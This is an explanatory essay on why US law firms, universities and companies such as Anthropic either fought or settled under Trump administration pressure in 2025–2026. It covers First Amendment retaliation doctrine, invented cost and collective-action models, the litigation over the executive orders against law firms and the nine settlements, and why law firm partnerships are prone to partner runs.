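# Why some institutions held to their commitments under government pressure and others gave way

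## Government pressure, institutional commitments and the choice to fight or settle

In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration pressed American law firms, universities, media companies and technology companies to change what they did, what they published or whom they served. Officials usually threatened them with the loss of a research grant, a contract, a merger approval or access to government buildings. Some institutions refused and sued. Others paid or changed their conduct to end the threat, and a few switched from one approach to the other. The administration's main stated reasons included national security and the enforcement of civil rights law, and judges have accepted some of its reasons and rejected others.

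Many of these institutions had already made public promises relevant to the government's demands. Universities had promised to govern their own teaching, law firms to represent unpopular clients, and AI companies to keep their models from being used in ways they considered unsafe. Such promises are easy to keep until someone with power over the institution wants an exception.

### What counts as holding and giving way

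A commitment is a rule, principle or promise that an institution has said will limit its conduct. An institution holds to a commitment if it keeps it in practice after a government demand, and gives way if it abandons it, whatever it says in public. A university gives way if its president denounces a demand and then signs the agreement, while a law firm that goes on representing the client holds to its commitment even if it says nothing. Neither term implies praise or blame, because a commitment can be foolish, a demand can be lawful and sensible, and an institution that gives way may be correcting its own fault.

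Partial compliance is common, and it can be judged fairly only one commitment at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is an example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that the company had agreed to remove most of its usage restrictions for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

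Silent compliance in advance is harder to see because an institution guesses what officials would dislike and stops doing it before anyone makes a demand. That leaves no letter or date, and often no written record of a decision. Masnick (2026), in *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, cites reporting by the legal commentator David Lat that the largest firms are mostly missing from the court challenges to administration policies. Fear would explain their absence, but so would conflicts with existing clients, and an outsider can rarely tell which is the reason.

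### The levers

A lever is the means by which a government applies pressure. Seven of them recur:

- **Grants.** An agency freezes or cancels research money, as the administration did to several universities in 2025. Salaries and laboratories depend on the money, so the harm starts at once.
- **Contracts.** An agency stops buying from the target or, more severely, forbids its other suppliers to deal with the target.
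- **Security clearances.** People who lose them cannot work on classified matters, and the clients who need such work go elsewhere.
- **Merger approval.** Two companies cannot complete a deal without a regulator's consent. Delay alone can be expensive.
- **Licences.** A broadcaster, for instance, needs one to operate, and a regulator can open a review of it.
- **Investigations.** These consume legal fees and management time even when the agency finds nothing.
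- **Access.** Officials control entry to buildings, meetings and press rooms.

Officials often use several levers at once. According to Morgan (2026) of the Washington Legal Foundation, the executive orders against four law firms stripped the firms' lawyers of security clearances, barred them from government contracts and jobs, and shut them out of federal buildings. The orders also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure requirement put pressure on the firms through their clients, and a firm can lose clients much faster than it can win a lawsuit. An institution's exposure to a lever is how much it stands to lose from it, and how soon.

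### Where lawful regulation ends

Governments use all seven levers lawfully every day. Agencies have to choose which research to fund and which supplier to hire, and regulators have to conduct investigations. But the purpose behind the use of a lever, or the condition attached to it, can make it unlawful. The main source of these limits is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Courts have developed three First Amendment doctrines that matter for institutions under pressure.

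The simplest legal claim is retaliation. The government may not punish a person or organisation for protected speech, even by withdrawing something that it was free to withdraw for another reason. The plaintiff has to show that it spoke, that the government did it real harm, and that the speech was the cause; the government can then answer that it would have acted anyway. Cause is usually the hard part to prove, and the proof depends heavily on how openly officials talk, so an administration that puts less of its anger in writing is harder to sue. In the Anthropic case, the district court found retaliation after reading officials' "contemporaneous words and deeds", which included a post by the president calling the company "radical left". But in February 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a preliminary order in favour of federal workers' unions, which had claimed that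 Trump ended collective bargaining at certain agencies to punish them. The court reasoned that the president's order cited national security and showed "no retaliatory animus on its face", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Voids Order Restoring Federal Union Contracts* (2026).

A second doctrine, unconstitutional conditions, answers the argument that whoever pays may set the terms. In 2003 Congress authorised billions of dollars to fight AIDS abroad and required the groups that took the money to oppose prostitution and sex trafficking explicitly. The Supreme Court struck down that requirement in 2013, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts for six justices, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* recounts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds*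 (2013), the government has wide latitude over the message inside a programme it funds, and none over what the recipient says outside it. The law firm Faegre Drinker added, in *Supreme Court Decides Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), that the rule applies even where the government had no duty to offer the money. An agency can therefore dictate what a university's grant pays for, but it risks violating the Constitution if it uses the grant to govern the rest of the campus. A University of Pennsylvania law review article, *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Constitutional Text*, says the case law "lacks a coherent account" of when such offers break the Constitution, so a university's lawyers can estimate its chances in court but can't say much more.

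The third doctrine covers informal coercion, where an official pressures someone without issuing an order. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and was investigating insurance endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA's complaint, she told one insurer that it could avoid liability for unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains the rule the justices applied, which is that an official may criticise a group as forcefully as she likes and try to persuade others to drop it, but may not use state power to punish or suppress its speech, or get a private company to do so for her. The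 First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* traces the ban on acting through a private company to a 1963 case about a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and had police follow up.

To tell persuasion from a threat, courts look at the official's tone, whether she has regulatory authority over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. The justices called these factors helpful guideposts and declined to make them a rigid test. *Vullo* also shows that lawful enforcement and coercion can be combined. Two of the insurers admitted providing illegal coverage and signed settlements that also barred them from future NRA-endorsed programmes, apparently including legal ones.

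The NRA got little out of its Supreme Court victory, which established only that the complaint, if true, described a violation. A unanimous Second Circuit panel then dismissed the suit on 17 July 2025 on the ground of qualified immunity, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Second Circuit dismisses NRA's free speech lawsuit against New York official* (2025). Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA again on 23 February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, more than eight years after the investigation began. An institution deciding whether to fight should probably put the value of eventual damages near zero, and it needs a court order that stops the harm.

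### Where courts defer to the executive

Judges are much more reluctant to give such orders when the government's means of pressure involves national security, most clearly when it involves security clearances. In the law firms' appeal, the government relied on *Lee v. Garland*, an earlier appellate ruling that courts cannot review clearance decisions. Foretek (2026) reports in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* that the government's lawyer told the judges in May 2026 that they could not review a revocation whatever the reason, even race or religion. According to The Texas Lawbook, Paul Clement replied for the firms that *Lee* concerned specific individuals, not the entire staff of several firms, and noted that the executive branch normally weighs thirteen factors for each person. If the government's reading prevails, a president could revoke clearances to punish a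 firm for its speech, and courts could not review the decision.

Courts also defer to the government on what it buys and from whom, but to a lesser degree. Two rulings on Anthropic show how far that deference extends. On 27 August 2026 the California district court struck down measures that included a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. It accepted that the Department of War could choose any AI vendor it liked, but held that national security was "not a blank check" to punish critics. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by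 a 2018 procurement security law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The two courts applied different statutes to different measures, so both rulings can stand. Together they suggest that a government has fairly wide discretion to refuse to buy from a company, but much less power to stop others from buying from it.

### The institution's choice

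An institution that receives a demand can compare two sums.

*Cost of fighting* = legal fees + harm before the ruling + (chance of losing × harm after a loss)

*Cost of settling* = price of the deal + lost reputation + (chance of a further demand × its cost)

An institution that would probably win in court can still lose less money by settling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that government pressure costs an institution $10 million a month. Fighting to a final ruling would take 18 months and $5 million in legal fees. The institution has a 70% chance of winning, and if it lost, the monthly losses would continue for another 24 months. The expected cost of fighting is therefore 5 + 180 + (0.3 × 240), or $257 million. The government offers to settle for $100 million. Losing clients and staff who object to the settlement would cost another $30 million, and there is a 40% chance that the government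 would make a further demand worth $50 million. The expected cost of settling is therefore 100 + 30 + (0.4 × 50), or $150 million.

A court can reduce this harm with a preliminary injunction, which blocks the government's action while the case is decided. A judge can grant one within days or weeks if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot later repair. If the injunction comes after a month and stays in force until the final ruling, the harm before that ruling falls from $180 million to $10 million.

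| Invented example, $ million | Fees | Harm before final ruling | Expected harm after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight, no injunction | 5 | 180 | 72 | 257 |
| Fight, injunction after one month | 5 | 10 | 72 | 87 |
| Fight, injunction lost again after six months | 5 | 120 | 72 | 197 |
| Settle | | | | 150 |

The merits of the case are the same in the first two rows. The institution will not know in advance which row it is in. With these figures, it should fight if it puts the chance of a quick and lasting injunction above about 63%, and otherwise settle.

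The third row is included because injunctions do not always last. Law360's *Split DC Circ. Halts Block Of DOD Escort Rule* reports that a divided D.C. Circuit panel paused an injunction against a Pentagon rule requiring escorts for reporters. Courts may also refuse to block the government's action in the first place. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the same court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, even though the judges thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime. Even winning may not end the legal expense. Four lower courts struck down the orders against the law firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026). The Justice Department said on 2 March 2026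 that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind, and the firms were back in court that May.

The cost of settling depends partly on the chance of further demands, which nobody can estimate well. If that chance rises from 40% to certainty in the example, and the next demand costs $150 million, settling costs $280 million in total. The institution should then fight even without an injunction. The early evidence from the law firms is mixed. Masnick reports Lat's view that the firms that made deals had not done so badly, but then argues that the deals had begun to cause new fights with the president.

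The comparison leaves out the timing of harm, which rarely arrives in equal monthly amounts. Clients who leave in the second month may not return when the firm wins in the eighteenth. An institution that would run out of cash in a year cannot wait for a ruling that takes longer, however good its odds of winning. Some leaders would also accept almost any loss rather than settle, because they think the institution exists to uphold the commitment. An analyst can count that belief as a very large reputational or moral harm from settling, but this explains little without independent evidence that the leaders held the belief beforehand.

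### The government's choice, and why nobody wants to go first

The discussion so far has treated the threat as fixed, but a government also has to decide whether retaliation is worth the trouble, and its decision may depend on how many institutions refuse together. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) models that decision for an employer, an accused person or a political faction facing a group of critics. Applying the model to a government facing institutions is an extension, though a natural one.

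A group of refusers, C, survives retaliation with probability q(C), and the government loses an amount d if the group survives. If the government fights, it crushes the group with probability 1 − q(C), so its expected gain from fighting is d[1 − q(C)]. It also loses an amount κ by retaliating, which would include litigation, bad publicity and the loss of whatever the institutions supply. The government fights when the expected gain exceeds κ, or equivalently when the group's chance of survival is below 1 − κ/d. Otherwise it backs down.

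Suppose again, for illustration, that d is 100 and retaliating costs the government 40, so it leaves alone any group whose survival chance q is 60% or more. The institutions do not know that the cost is 40. If they think any figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely, they put the chance that the government fights at 1 − q, and the chance that it fights and wins at (1 − q)². Each member loses 100 if the government fights and wins.

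| Institutions refusing together | Chance of survival, q | Government's expected gain from fighting | What it does | Expected loss to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80 | fights | 64 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 65 | fights | 42 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 50 | fights | 25 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 45 | fights | 20 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 30 | folds | 9 |

A larger group is less likely to be attacked and more likely to survive an attack. Suppose that keeping its commitment is worth 15 to each institution. If five refuse together, each comes out ahead, because its expected loss is only 9. In any smaller group, the expected loss is more than 15, and each member would do better to settle. This is a collective-action problem, because each institution does better to settle unless it can count on the other four to refuse. The first to refuse faces an expected loss of 64 while it is alone, and it comes out ahead only if four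 others join it before the government attacks.

Institutions differ in how many others must join them before they will act, and Cashman shows why the cautious may not follow the bold. In his example, one person has already signed a public letter, and four others would sign if the total number of names, including their own, reached two, three, five and five respectively. The first two sign, which brings the total to three. Neither of the last two then signs, because one more name would raise the total only to four, although both would be safe if they signed together. Cashman calls this stopping point the exposure barrier. Agreeing to sign at noon does not overcome it, since one of them may lose their nerve. His remedy is a contract under which a trusted party collects signatures in secret and publishes them all at once, and only when there are enough to protect everyone who signed.

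The model may not transfer neatly to these institutions. Cashman's critics become targets by speaking, whereas the administration often named its target first, and an institution already under an executive order has no secrecy left to protect. Its peers, however, still risk becoming targets if they support it in public. The model also assumes that adding a member never makes the others less safe, and it holds the government's stakes fixed. Defeat by five institutions could well embarrass a president more than defeat by one. If d rises to 150 for the group of five, the expected gain from fighting is 45, which exceeds the cost of 40, so the government attacks. Peers who expect to benefit from a precedent that someone else wins also have a reason to stay out even when joining would be safe.

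The behavioural evidence comes from individuals. Cashman cites an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 Berkeley undergraduates voted on a contested question about women's sports. Attaching names to votes cut support for the socially unpopular position by roughly half. When students could have their names revealed only if enough others had voted the same way, participation and dissent stayed close to secret-ballot levels. A board of trustees may behave differently because it has lawyers and an endowment.

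In the model, critics who are too frightened to speak never become targets, so there is no retaliation against them to record. If they find a way to speak together, recorded attacks on them begin, even as the suppression of their views declines. The number of government attacks can therefore rise while institutions are becoming freer, and a year with few attacks may be one in which every institution complied silently before the government demanded anything.

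## The law firms: four sued and nine made deals

In the spring of 2025, thirteen large American law firms faced much the same threat from the White House. President Trump signed executive orders against five of them. Four of the five sued, and the fifth, Paul Weiss, made a deal within a week. Eight more firms made deals before Trump had signed anything against them.

Trump had begun with a narrower measure. On 25 February he told agencies to suspend the security clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted Trump, and to end the government's dealings with the firm. Covington said it would keep representing Smith, and it neither sued nor made a deal.

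### What the orders did

The order against Perkins Coie followed on 6 March and set the pattern. Two Justice Department lawyers, Woodward and Kambli (2026), in *Brief for Appellants*, later described the four orders that reached court as identical in substance. Each had five main sections:

- Section 1 set out the president's grievances against the firm.
- Section 2 told agencies to suspend all security clearances at the firm immediately, pending a review of whether they were "consistent with the national interest", and to withdraw any government property or services the firm used.
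- Section 3 told agencies to make federal contractors disclose any business they did with the firm, and to end, as far as the law allowed, any contract for which someone had hired it.
- Section 4 dealt with racial discrimination. It told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to review hiring and promotion at large law firms generally.
- Section 5 told agencies to limit the firm's access to federal buildings and officials, and to stop hiring its employees without a waiver.

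Trump objected to the firms' clients, to lawyers who had worked for them and to their hiring. Perkins Coie had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and had hired Fusion GPS, the research company behind a dossier on Trump and Russia. Trump also objected to its lawsuits over election laws. Jenner & Block had rehired Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor on Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and had taken cases on immigration and transgender rights. WilmerHale had employed Mueller himself and two of his colleagues. Susman Godfrey had represented Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, in lawsuits over false claims about the 2020 election. Paul Weiss had links to Mark Pomerantz, who had helped to investigate Trump in New York. Trump accused all five firms of racial discrimination.

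In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Howell (2025) set out facts that the government mostly did not dispute, and several of them weaken the stated reasons for targeting the firm. Everyone who had worked with Fusion GPS had left the firm at least three years earlier. About 24 of its 2,500 employees held clearances, and none of them had worked on the Fusion GPS matter. Trump had accused the firm of "percentage quotas", but its 2019 announcement concerned the Mansfield Rule, which requires that women, minority, LGBTQ and disabled lawyers make up at least 30% of the candidates considered for senior roles. The rule does not determine who gets the job. Trump had also cited a court's sanctions against the firm's lawyers, which totaled $8,700 and were imposed on three lawyers for filing a duplicate motion.

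### The nine deals

Trump signed the order against Paul Weiss on 14 March. Five days later the firm told a judge in New Jersey that a client had already dismissed it because of the order, and on 20 March it made a deal. It promised $40 million of free legal work during Trump's term for causes such as helping veterans and combating antisemitism. It also agreed to abandon its diversity policies and to take on free work from across the political spectrum. Trump rescinded the order in a new one, in which he listed the terms and stated that the firm had acknowledged "wrongdoing" by Pomerantz. Pomerantz said he had done nothing wrong.

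| Date (2025) | Firm | Free legal work promised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| 28 March | Skadden | $100 million |
| 1 April | Willkie Farr & Gallagher | $100 million |
| 2 April | Milbank | $100 million |
| 11 April | Kirkland & Ellis | $125 million |
| 11 April | Latham & Watkins | $125 million |
| 11 April | A&O Shearman | $125 million |
| 11 April | Simpson Thacher & Bartlett | $125 million |
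| 11 April | Cadwalader | $100 million |
| | Total | $940 million |

Paul Weiss, already under an order, promised less than half of what any of the eight later firms promised to avoid one. Six of those eight (all but Willkie and Cadwalader) were also under some official pressure when they settled. They were among twenty law firms that the EEOC had written to on 17 March, demanding information about their diversity programmes.

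The public knows the later terms mainly from Trump's posts on Truth Social and the firms' own statements. Skadden agreed to work for causes that it and the president both supported, and Trump added that it had renounced "illegal DEI discrimination" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Milbank's terms were similar. Two Democrats in Congress, Representative Jamie Raskin and Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked the White House and the firms for details, and on 22 April they called the replies they had received inadequate. Trump's second order lists the terms for Paul Weiss, but that list is the White House's account of them. It is unclear whether a signed agreement exists for each of the other deals, who chooses the cases, or what happens if a firm turns one down. Howell wrote in a footnote that the published terms seemed "only to forestall, rather than eliminate," the threat of an order.

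### The four suits

| Firm | Order | Suit | First court order | Final ruling | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | 6 March | 11 March | 12 March | 2 May | Beryl Howell |
| Jenner & Block | 25 March | 28 March | 28 March | 23 May | John Bates |
| WilmerHale | 27 March | 28 March | 28 March | 27 May | Richard Leon |
| Susman Godfrey | 9 April | 11 April | 15 April | 27 June | Loren AliKhan |

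Every firm that sued won a temporary restraining order, a short emergency block, within four days. Final rulings took between seven and eleven weeks. Perkins Coie's first block covered sections 1, 3 and 5 but not the clearances, which was all the firm had asked for at that stage, according to Lawfare. This was probably sensible, because the sections on contractors and buildings threatened far more of the firm's income and were easier to challenge. The first orders in the later cases were also partial, which left the government able to suspend the clearances of one lawyer at Jenner and two at WilmerHale by May.

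In their complaints, all four firms claimed that Trump had violated the First Amendment by punishing them for their clients and opinions, and the Fifth Amendment by doing so without the required notice and hearing. They also argued that the orders interfered with their clients' right to a lawyer and that the president had no power to discipline lawyers in this way.

All four judges found retaliation and ruled the orders unconstitutional. They included appointees of both parties, with Bates appointed by George W. Bush and Howell by Barack Obama. Howell gave Perkins Coie judgment on eight of its nine claims. Besides retaliation, she held that the order unlawfully forced disclosure of the firm's business relationships, violated equal protection by singling the firm out, and was unconstitutionally vague. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department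 of Justice*, the order was vague partly because it did not explain which diversity policies it prohibited.

The judges disagreed on several secondary points:

- Howell did not need to decide whether Trump had usurped the courts' role. Leon ruled for WilmerHale on that claim.
- Howell accepted the equal protection claim. Leon thought WilmerHale had not identified a group of similar firms that Trump had treated better.
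- Howell found a breach of the clients' Fifth Amendment right to counsel. Leon was unpersuaded, because WilmerHale had not shown that its clients could not find other good lawyers.
- Bates refused to forbid future action based on the grievances in section 1. He wrote that Jenner had "no more right to silence the Executive Branch" than the executive had to silence Jenner. The other three judges did forbid it.

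Each ruling protected only the firm that had sued. Howell confirmed this on 20 May, when the government asked her to clarify her order. The eight firms that had settled in advance therefore gained a useful precedent but no protection.

In many of its defences, the government argued that the judges should not decide the case yet, or at all. Howell rejected six of these. The government argued that Perkins Coie could not challenge section 3 because the firm had not shown that it worked on any particular government contract. But its fifteen largest clients, which supplied almost a quarter of its revenue, all held federal contracts or subcontracts and competed for more, and many also used the firm for work unrelated to those contracts. The government also argued that the challenge to section 5 came too early because agencies had not yet issued guidance on buildings and hiring, and that section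 1 was only the president's opinion. This last defence is much stronger for section 1 alone than for an order that attaches penalties to the opinion, and Bates made the same distinction.

All four judges relied on the fact that the security clearance suspensions were blanket ones, imposed without assessing whether any particular lawyer could keep a secret. Bates reasoned that suspending everyone at once involved no prediction about any individual. AliKhan pointed to nearly identical clauses in the orders against other firms as a sign of retaliation.

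### The government's case

The government states its position most fully in the appeal brief that Woodward and Kambli filed on 6 March 2026. Their first and longest argument is about security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court held that outsiders without expertise cannot second-guess the executive's prediction about who might endanger national security. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024) the D.C. Circuit applied that rule to constitutional claims. Lee had worked for the FBI for ten years and lost his clearance after failing two polygraph tests. He alleged discrimination and retaliation for his speech, and the court held that it could not consider either claim.

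Woodward and Kambli argued that it makes no difference whether the president suspends one clearance or hundreds. They also argued that if the fault was skipping individual reviews, the judges could have ordered those reviews. The judges instead ordered agencies to restore the clearances at once, and three of the judges expressly told agencies to stop reviewing the clearances. This objection to the remedy seems to be the government's best argument. The firms can reply that restoring a clearance is the natural remedy for retaliation, but a judge who finds retaliation has to examine why the president acted, and *Lee* appears to forbid that.

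In their second argument, Woodward and Kambli defended the EEOC review by saying that Congress already requires the commission to fight employment discrimination, that the president may direct agencies under him, and that section 4 covers large firms in general. They said the review did not begin as revenge on these four firms, because the administration had announced a campaign against unlawful diversity programmes in January 2025, before it issued any of the orders. They added that answering the EEOC's letters had been voluntary, and that most firms had not replied. The commission had agreed as much in February 2026, when it settled a lawsuit by three law students. By then, though, some firms had reached settlements with the EEOC. Another recipient, Goodwin Procter, had handed over more than 200 pages about its employment practices and given up its Mansfield certification.

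The government argued that agencies had not yet carried out sections 3 and 5, which covered contracts and buildings, and might do so lawfully. An agency could, for instance, bar someone from a building because of a specific security concern. The government also argued that the orders told agencies to stay within the law, and that a court should not strike down a whole order because some uses of it would be illegal. It denied that the firms had any property right in other companies' contracts.

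The brief answers the retaliation claim by arguing that the First Amendment does not protect much of what Trump complained about, including racial discrimination in hiring, baseless litigation, and what Weissmann and Mueller did as government officials. It adds that presidents have used federal purchasing to fight discrimination since at least the 1940s. Even if Trump was wrong about the firms' hiring, the brief argues, a mistaken belief about discrimination is not hostility to speech. It also argues that if some of his reasons were improper, the orders should still stand because he would have signed them for the proper reasons alone.

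The text of the orders makes that last claim hard to accept. In section 3 of the Perkins Coie order, Trump justified cutting off contractors by citing "anti-democratic election changes" and falsified documents as well as racial discrimination. Goodwin had taken part in the same Mansfield programme but never received an executive order, which suggests that Trump did not choose firms based on hiring practices alone. Jenner replied in its brief that "to read the Order is to refute that argument", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026).

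The firms also used the Paul Weiss deal as evidence. WilmerHale pointed out that Trump had labelled Paul Weiss a national security risk and then withdrawn the order in exchange for promises. A real security risk would not normally disappear within six days because a firm offered free legal work. The government says Paul Weiss and the eight others had agreed to correct their practices. That could explain why Trump dropped the complaint about discrimination, but it doesn't explain why Paul Weiss's lawyers could safely have their clearances back.

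Finally, Woodward and Kambli asked the court to judge each section separately. They said the court orders forbidding future use of section 1, read literally, would stop a cabinet secretary from declining to appoint a lawyer from one of the firms to a senior policy post. If the court ruled section by section, the government could lose on contracts and access to buildings but still recover its power over clearances.

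### The appeal

The Justice Department appealed all four rulings between June and August 2025. The federal shutdown that autumn delayed the appeals by a month, and in November Kambli replaced the government lawyer who had been defending the orders, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. The department also asked the D.C. Circuit to hold the appeals until it had decided the case of Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer whose clearance Trump had revoked in a separate memorandum. Reuters' *Trump administration loses bid to delay appeals over law firm executive orders* reported that the court refused and combined the appeals. Combining them may help the government on the clearance question, because Trump had named Zaid personally, so the judges' point about blanket suspensions fits his case less well.

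On 2 March 2026 the Justice Department moved to drop its appeals in the law firm cases, and all the parties agreed. WilmerHale called the decision "clearly the right one", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders* (2026). Less than a day later the department asked to withdraw the motion. An administration official described the first filing as inadvertent. Perkins Coie told the court that the department had reversed course "at the President's direction". The firms opposed the reversal, but on 16 March the court allowed the appeals to continue.

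Judges Sri Srinivasan and Cornelia Pillard, both Obama appointees, and Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee, heard the case on 14 May. Kambli concentrated on security clearances. He argued that courts could not review a revocation even if it was ordered because someone had refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. Srinivasan and Pillard asked whether a president could strip clearances from a group because of its racial makeup. Rao asked whether precedent left the court any room to decide the matter, as Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026) reported. Paul Clement, for the firms, argued that lawyers elsewhere would learn that they could not both keep a clearance and sue the administration. If he is right, a government victory on section 2 alone would affect far more people than the two dozen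 at Perkins Coie who held clearances.

In May, observers expected a decision within weeks. No decision appears to have come by early December 2026, almost seven months after the argument, so the four district court rulings still protect the firms.

### Whether the deals held

There is little public evidence that the firms have done the work they promised. Masnick (2026), a critic of the deals, wrote in *paul weiss* in July 2026 that it was unclear whether the firms had done any of the free work for Trump's causes. Nobody outside the firms and the White House can easily check, because the announcements gave dollar totals but included no public list of cases and no requirement to report on them. If a firm counts work it would have done anyway, the deal might cost it far less than the announced sum.

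The White House did look for new uses for the firms. On 28 April 2025, less than three weeks after the last deals, Trump ordered the attorney general to arrange legal help, including free help from private lawyers, for police officers facing what he considered unjust legal costs. Eight of the nine deals mention law enforcement, so commentators read the order as a request to the firms that had settled. Masnick also mentions reports from 2025 that Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, had asked the firms to help negotiate trade deals, with an unclear result. Both requests went beyond the White House's first examples, veterans and antisemitism, though they arguably fit the deals' loose wording. They are weaker evidence of a second round of threats, because there is no public sign that Trump threatened to issue an order against a firm for refusing.

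Skadden and Milbank, which had both made deals, had joined legal challenges to the administration's policies by July 2025. Susman Godfrey, one of the firms that sued, also represents the American Bar Association, the largest lawyers' organisation in the country, in a separate challenge to the law firm orders. The Justice Department has renewed its attempt to disqualify the firm from that case on the ground that the firm's lawyers might have to testify, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*.

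## Why partnerships facing the same threat chose differently

The nine firms that made deals probably did not expect to lose in court, since Perkins Coie had won an emergency block before any of them settled. John Morley, a Yale law professor who studies how law firms fail, thinks even a short fight was dangerous for some of them because of how they are owned. David McGowan, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks the firms could have survived a fight and chose not to try.

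### How a partner run starts

Morley's explanation predates the orders. *Why Law Firms Collapse* examined 37 large firms that had failed since 1988 and found that many were profitable and up to date on their debts when they closed. Brobeck, Phleger & Harrison of San Francisco earned about $64 million in 2002 and dissolved in February 2003. Airlines and carmakers in far worse condition have gone through bankruptcy and kept operating.

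Morley traces the difference to ownership. In most of the United States, professional ethics rules allow only lawyers to own a share of a law firm, so the partners own it and take its profits as their pay. When profits fall, the partners' pay falls automatically because no outside shareholders absorb the loss. The rules also forbid non-compete agreements. A partner can leave for a rival at any time, take willing clients along and ask the firm to return the capital he or she put in. Howrey, a firm that failed in 2011, paid departed partners more than $113 million of capital in its last full year, when its revenue was $262 million.

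Each departure hurts the partners who remain, because the firm still has to pay for the empty office, the bank loans and the pensions. The first to leave also tend to be partners who bring in more money than they are paid, since rivals can offer them the biggest raises. Staying to the end is also risky, because if a firm goes bankrupt after a year of insolvency, creditors can try to reclaim a full year's pay from a partner who stayed, but only two months' pay from one who left ten months before the bankruptcy. The Practice's *Why Law Firms Collapse* (2017), a shorter version of Morley's paper, compares the result to a run on a bank, in which each depositor has reason to withdraw because others might.

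The following figures are invented. A firm has 100 partners who share its profits equally. Each brings in $5 million a year, and the firm has fixed costs of $200 million a year, so each earns $3 million. Ten partners would leave if their pay fell below $2.9 million, ten more if it fell below $2.8 million, and so on down to $2.0 million. A government order then scares away clients worth $20 million a year, spread evenly across the partners.

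| Invented example | Partners | Revenue ($m) | Profit ($m) | Pay per partner ($m) | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 100 | 500 | 300 | 3.00 | nobody |
| After clients leave | 100 | 480 | 280 | 2.80 | 10 partners |
| After the first departures | 90 | 432 | 232 | 2.58 | 30 partners |
| After the second departures | 60 | 288 | 88 | 1.47 | all 60 |

Losing 4% of its revenue destroys this firm. If everyone had stayed, each partner would have kept earning $2.8 million, which was enough to satisfy 90 of them. A real firm can slow the collapse by cutting staff or paying its most valuable partners more, though that leaves less for the other partners.

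Real collapses also start from fairly mild trouble. In the year before they failed, the firms' revenue averaged a little over 80% of its level two years earlier, and profits per partner a little over 90%. In Morley's account, partners compare their firm's pay with its rivals' pay, so trouble at one firm gives them a reason to move, while a slump that hurts every firm does not. Jenkens & Gilchrist of Dallas shrank from 600 lawyers to 281 in five years after a tax-shelter scandal that cost it $81.55 million, a sum Morley thinks it could easily have paid if its partners had stayed. An executive order against one named firm likewise puts that firm at a disadvantage to its rivals.

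Morley's best evidence that ownership matters is Slater and Gordon, a law firm in Australia and Britain with outside shareholders. The firm had $741 million of debt that it could not repay, but it kept paying its lawyers while creditors negotiated. Hedge funds eventually took 95% of the shares, and the firm survived. Morley concedes that one firm is not a controlled experiment.

### Why deal firms were more exposed

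Partners who work on mergers and other deals can leave a firm more easily than trial lawyers can. In Capitalisn't's podcast interview *The Economics of Law Firms' Resistance to Trump, with John Morley*, Morley pointed out that a merger may take a month or two and a lawsuit five years, so a deal lawyer who leaves has less unfinished work. Deal lawyers also tend to move in teams, and a firm loses more when one of its stars in deal work leaves.

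In the invented example, a litigation firm might have the same finances but partners who are less willing to leave. The first ten would go only if their pay fell below $2.5 million. The same loss of clients would cut pay to $2.8 million, so nobody would leave. Even if ten partners left for some other reason, pay would fall only to $2.58 million and the rest would stay.

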